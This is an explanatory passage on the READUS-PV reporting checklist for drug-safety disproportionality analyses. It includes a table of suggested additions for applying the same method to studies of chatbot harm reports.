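### What a published signal should disclose

Drug researchers have a checklist for publishing disproportionality analyses, called READUS-PV. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) describes how 34 experts developed it through surveys and votes. It makes 32 recommendations for a paper's main text and 12 for the abstract. The experts were responding to research showing that over 75 per cent of published analyses left out essential details and more than two thirds overstated or misread their findings.

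In their explanatory guide, *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) tell authors to put "disproportionality analysis" in the title and to avoid misleading phrases such as "increased risk". A study of chatbot complaints could follow that advice unchanged. Other items would need additions, and the right-hand column of the table lists some suggested ones.

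| READUS-PV asks authors to state | An AI version should add |
|---|---|
| The database, who runs it and what it covers | Who could report, through which channels and in which languages |
| How they grouped drugs | Model versions, dates of harm, and any apps built on the same model |
| How they coded harms | Whether people or software did the coding, and how accurate it was for each group |
| Which reports they included and excluded | How they determined each person's group, and how many reports of each harm lacked it |
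| How many reports remained at each stage | How many described the same event or shared the same text |
| Results with intervals, and any sensitivity analyses | All four cell counts, the negative controls, results before publicity and without the leading product, and the reporting factor that would explain the signal away |
| Funding and conflicts of interest | Whether the AI company supplied data or could block publication |

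A checklist cannot make biased reports reliable, and READUS-PV's authors say it does not assess whether a signal is valid. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* says the checklist's value in reducing false positives is speculative until someone tests it on real studies. Before anyone relied on an AI version, researchers could test it by giving reviewers papers with and without the extra details and seeing whether the details helped them catch more false signals.
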